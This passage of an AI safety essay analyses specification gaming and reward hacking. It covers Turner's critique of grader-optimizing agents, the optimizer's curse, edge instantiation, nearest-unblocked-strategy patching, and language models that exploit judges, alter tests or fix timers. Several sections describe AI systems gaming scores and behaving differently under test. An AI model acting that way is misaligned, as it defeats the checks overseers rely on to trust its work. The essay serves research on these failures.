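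They also explain why even the successes rarely appear in scientific papers. An exploit usually gets in the way of the question the researchers were studying. Papers also tend to describe only the final, successful experiments, so when a researcher fixes a bug and starts again, readers never learn how many runs came before.

Reporting only successes also makes exploits look easier to find than they are. Suppose an exploit appears on average once in a million tries and each search stops after 10,000. About 1% of the searches find it. Because it is equally likely to turn up at any point, those searches find it after about 5,000 tries on average. Someone who heard only about the successful searches would underestimate the average number of tries needed by a factor of 200. This could partly explain the low trial counts for some of the exploits in the table.

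There is also an opposite bias, because unnoticed exploits go unreported. Krčah discovered his somersaulting poles only by watching them, and the StarCraft team at first mistook the rising rewards for progress. An exploit that raises the score by a believable amount may be published as a good result. Dramatic exploits are easier to spot and make better stories, so they are probably overrepresented among known cases.

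Success rates are more reliable when researchers report every run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did this for the final settings of their Atari experiments, including the two Q*bert runs that did not find the blinking platforms and the Seaquest runs that never learned to surface. The 50 populations that failed to evolve EQU and the three unseeded language-model runs are especially useful because they were controls, so a failure was as informative as a success.

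## What the cases imply for arguments about AI systems as strong searchers

In most of these cases, the search took place during training, and the resulting player or program did not search. Arguments about strong search usually concern an agent that searches whenever it acts. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that one common proposal for such agents is a mistake. In that proposal, an actor suggests plans and a grader rates them, for example by how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor aims only for the highest possible rating.

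Turner objects that this actor has no interest in diamonds. If some strange plan would make the grader wrongly return an enormous number, the actor would prefer it to any plan that produces diamonds, so it has a reason to look for such a plan. If the grader scored plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them, the actor would look for plans that Einstein would overrate, which doesn't require tampering with a physical device.

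Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares only about what his mother would rate as working hard. At first, both do their homework. Then the second child starts to spend time near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher and unknowingly rates those plans higher. If he became clever enough to work out exactly how she judges plans, he might find that scribbling odd symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted makes his mental model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child can make mistakes too, but he isn't looking for flaws in anyone's judgment.

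### How the number of plans matters

When a grader's ratings are uncertain, an agent that picks the highest-rated plan tends to pick one that is rated too high. This is the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the agent compares more plans. For a rough calculation, assume that all plans are equally good, that the grader's errors usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that one plan in a million fools the grader completely.

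| Plans compared | Average error in the winner's rating, from ordinary errors | Chance that a plan that fools the grader is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 points | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points | 1% |
| 1 million | 4.9 points | 63% |

Ordinary errors grow slowly. The greater danger is the rare plan that fools the grader, because the agent will choose that plan whenever it considers it, and an agent that compares all possible plans is certain to consider it.

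Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He would therefore abandon the design instead of trying to strengthen the grader. He also thinks capable agents don't need to work this way. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that his planning depends mostly on the habits that bring those plans to mind. An agent that knows its judgment is fallible also has a reason to avoid ways of planning that would find and exploit errors in that judgment.

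Producing a plausible option is different from searching for the one with the highest score. A language model asked for 600 words praising a company will probably write an ordinary essay. A search through all possible 600-word texts for the one that scores highest on a crude measure of positivity might return the word "good" 600 times.

Comparing fewer plans reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. People join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies after considering only a few ideas. Sometimes other people have shaped those ideas to persuade them, but sometimes they are led there by their own sincere reasoning. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have to consider far more ideas than one person does, which would move it down the table. And if searching for plans makes a system more effective, developers have a reason to build in that search, and training may produce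 it even if they don't.

Few of the cases involve an agent that plans as it acts. The closest is the pendulum controller in *Dream-MPC*, which improved its next few actions inside a learned model. Its predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones. This fits Turner's view that limited planning need not lead to serious exploitation, but the result comes from only one simple task.

### Extreme results without a global search

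*Edge instantiation*, an undated article on the reference site Arbital, describes a related problem that concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. For many goals, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one that looks bizarre to people. An early proposal was to give an AI system the goal of making humans smile, and Yudkowsky replied that the system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

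The faces are tiny because the goal depends on their number and not their size. With a kilogram of material, a system could make a thousand faces weighing a gram each, or a trillion weighing a nanogram each. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push other, unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

Local searches have also reached extremes. Sims's creatures grew tall because nothing in the score limited their height, and Eurisko filled its fleet almost to the limit of 100 ships. The lens over 20 meters thick is what Russell's point would predict if the score did not penalize thickness. These searches reached extremes through steps that each improved the score, or at least did not lower it, without comparing all the options.

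A local search stops short of the maximum when the steps toward it don't raise the score. Someone who assumed that the Q*bert search returned the global maximum would have predicted a score near a million, or better, in every test game. The three trained players together reached the blinking platforms in only 8 of 90 games. Knowing where the maximum lies therefore does little to predict what a local search will do, unless one also knows which routes lead there.

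The natural remedy of asking the system for a result that is merely good enough can still fail. In another of Arbital's examples, a system earns 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The system can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep pouring in case one of them fails or someone removes water, and this floods the workshop.

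Lyu and colleagues' judge also gave only 1 or 0, and empty answers still spread on hard problems, but not on easy ones. Limiting the score may therefore be enough to prevent such exploits where the intended behavior is already reliable.

The article also considers an agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. Flooding the room meets that standard too, so the result depends on how the agent generates its plans. If one part of the program happens to select for plans that take up little disk space, and the flooding plan is shorter to write down, the agent may flood the room even though its final test would accept other plans too. Similarly, a designer may remove the search for the highest score from one place and leave another search running elsewhere, and training is the most obvious place to look for one.

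Arbital describes the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents, which have fewer extreme options. The older cases can't test the claim about advanced agents, but they show that extreme results can appear well before an agent is capable of planning.

### Training as the search

Turner's argument about graders concerns what an agent is trying to do, and he explicitly excludes the scores that a training program uses to adjust the agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that training an agent with rewards doesn't generally produce an agent that seeks reward. Reward changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. An agent that earned rewards for eating pizza might come to want pizza. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward. In a 2023 note, he limited the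 essay to policy gradient methods in which the agent doesn't use a model of the world to plan. Proximal Policy Optimization, which trained the hide-and-seek agents, is one of these methods.

The exploits in Q*bert and hide-and-seek are therefore compatible with his argument. They contradict a broader conclusion a reader might draw from it, that a system is safe from exploits if it has no agent that searches over plans. Selection on a flawed score can produce exploits without such an agent. The Q*bert player never compared the blinking platforms with ordinary play, and GenProg's edited programs could not consider anything. Ofria's organisms were short self-copying programs, yet they behaved differently under test, which in a person would suggest deliberate deception.

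Critics of Turner's position can go further and argue that a policy's higher reward is itself a reason to expect training to move toward it, whatever happens inside the agent. An agent that understands the world and acts to get reward should score at least as well as one that just tries to do the task, and better wherever the score has a flaw. By this reasoning, enough training would produce the reward seeker even though nobody designed it.

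Turner replies that training can adjust an agent only on the basis of what the agent has actually done. He imagines a glitch in StarCraft that pays a million points after a sequence of 300 precise actions. If a policy takes each correct action with a probability of 90%, it completes the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts, because

0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴

An agent that chose each action in the glitch's long sequence correctly 99% of the time would complete it in about one of every 20 attempts. Training could therefore reinforce the glitch only if something else had already led the agent to reliably take nearly every one of those actions.

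The controlled experiments support him on this. Lenski and colleagues' organisms never evolved EQU when simpler functions earned no reward, and the unseeded language model never learned to exploit its judge.

But we can't assume that a complex strategy is out of reach just because the search is local. EQU evolved when simpler functions were also rewarded, and large language models have acquired elaborate abilities through small adjustments to random weights. Anyone arguing that training won't reach a particular exploit has to show that the steps leading to it aren't rewarded.

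Whether the search happens in training or in the agent still matters after training ends. The Q*bert player learned a routine for one bug in one game. If someone fixed the bug, the player could not look for another until training resumed. An agent that chose its actions by their predicted score could start looking at once, even in a game it had never played. Lyu and colleagues' model is an intermediate case. Its habit of answering "{" worked on thousands of problems because the same judge graded them all, but it would be useless against a judge that rejected the symbol.

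Selection is also a problem for Turner's alternative, because developers still have to train an agent to care about diamonds or hard work, and a flawed reward can instill something slightly different. A child whose parents rewarded him for hard work might come to value difficulty itself and enroll in harder and harder courses, getting worse grades without trying to fool anyone. The boat that circled the lagoon may be a simple example of this, since the rewards taught it to hit targets instead of racing, and it could pursue targets without any interest in the score.

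Some systems use both kinds of search. AlphaZero, for example, which plays chess and Go, learns to estimate how good a position is and then searches ahead for moves that lead to good positions. If its estimates contain errors, the search will tend to favor positions it overrates. The rules of a board game determine who has won, so further training can correct the errors. A system that searched for plans people would approve of would have no equally reliable result to learn from.

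### Whether a patch ends the problem

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that if designers prohibit one bad solution at a time, an AI system will find another that differs from the last by about as much as it takes to avoid the penalty. In its example, a system has the goal of making people happy and, as it becomes more capable, considers giving them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, it turns to cocaine. When they prohibit all the drugs on a list, it starts to research a new one. When they prohibit it from giving people drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do so.

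The argument requires the system to be an agent that pursues outcomes, or to run "some other search" that could find a similar solution for the same reason. The possibilities must also be too varied for the designers to list. In tic-tac-toe, designers could prohibit the center square and check that no other square serves quite the same purpose, but they couldn't check every chemical. Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have an exact definition of winning, so they don't need an endless list of prohibited ways to play.

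The prediction applies to any kind of search, so it should hold for local search too, and several of the cases support it. Somersaulting poles replaced Krčah's towers, the carbon search broke a second physical law, and a new empty answer spread after Lyu and colleagues blocked the first. The replacement wasn't always similar to the original, because a local search moves to whatever rewarded option it can reach next. In the carbon and language-model cases, that option was a different flaw.

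Other patches worked, such as shuffling the food and poison, or checking the assistant's writing style in *Gaia2*. Ofria succeeded only on his third attempt. The collection is too small and selective to show how often a first patch is enough.

A commenter named Paul, writing below the article, agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it will matter much in practice. He expects sensible developers to avoid a design that maximizes one thing and adds penalties for bad solutions, because it looks hopeless to him. The article's author suspects that they disagree about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space," and expects that Paul's preferred designs would do this too once someone had worked out the details.

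Some of the evidence since then favors the more pessimistic view of what developers will do. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area, and the seekers went on to ride boxes inside it. Li and colleagues first told their kernel-writing model not to cheat, and then had to fix the timer. These were research projects where a failed patch did little harm, so they don't show that developers would rely on such patches when the stakes were high.

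Arbital suggests confining a system to strategies that people have already approved, instead of lengthening the list of prohibitions. This would rule out most exploits, along with any good solution that nobody had thought of. It would have excluded both Thompson's circuit and the gait in which the robot flipped onto its back.

### Whether simulators exaggerate the danger

Most of the cases come from games and simulators, which may be unusually easy to exploit. Their programmers take shortcuts, the search program can start again after every failure, and another attempt takes very little time or computing power. The 380 million games of hide-and-seek that came before box surfing would take about 290 years in a single real arena, at 24 seconds each.

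Real settings also punish failure. If an attempted exploit succeeds with probability p, gains G when it works and costs L when it fails, trying it pays on average only if

p > L / (G + L)

In a simulator, the loss from a failed attempt, L, is often close to zero, so an exploit that works one time in a hundred can still earn a reward for the search to build on. If a success instead gains 100 and a failure loses 300, attempts must succeed more than 75% of the time to come out ahead on average. A learner that starts well below that rate would abandon the exploit long before becoming good at it.

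That protection depends on someone noticing the failures. If only one failed attempt in a hundred leads to a penalty, the average penalty per failure falls from 300 to 3, and the exploit is worth trying if it succeeds more than about 3% of the time. Some exploits also don't look like failures to the people who would impose the penalty, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera.

Of the three kinds of exploit, only physics bugs are limited to simulated worlds. Scoring loopholes and measurement errors can occur wherever someone uses a score. Thompson ran his search on a physical chip, and the weak point in his early tests was a small error in a real voltage meter. The tax shelter and Massachusetts lottery cases involved no simulator.

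Where a system is trained matters as well as where it is used. Developers train language models on programming tasks in contained environments, where the models can make many thousands of attempts and failure has little consequence, and then let them work on real software. Habits learned in training can persist in that work, where failure can do real harm. The risk of harm would discourage a search carried out on real software, but it can't prevent a model from learning a habit before it gets there.

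### Agents that already know about exploits

High costs are a weaker barrier to an agent that understands the system. Jerry Selbee found a flaw in a lottery using a brochure and some arithmetic, without first buying thousands of losing tickets. A capable language model may likewise write a complete exploit in one attempt, using what it has read about timers and test files.

This makes local search less reassuring. A small model that almost never writes an empty answer gives training little to reinforce. If a more capable model produces an exploit in one attempt out of a hundred, a training run with 256 attempts per step would include two or three examples in its first step. The training method would be just as local, but the model's knowledge would have let it reach an exploit it would otherwise have been unlikely to find. Rajan's audit shows how much models can differ in their ability to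 find flaws, although the models in it were told to look for them.

In 2022, Turner doubted that an agent would think about reward early enough in training for reward to reinforce those thoughts. He now considers reward seeking more likely, because language models already know what reward is before their reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He argues that most of what people call reward hacking consists of finding unintended ways to pass a task, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and doesn't show that a model values the reward itself.

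It is hard to tell from behavior whether a model that alters a test is after the reward or has learned to treat passing tests as the task. Its written reasoning doesn't settle this, because a sentence about getting a higher reward could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of AI reasoning in its training texts. Turner proposes letting a model choose between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward. He would count it as strong evidence against his prediction if a model, without training aimed at producing this behavior, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.
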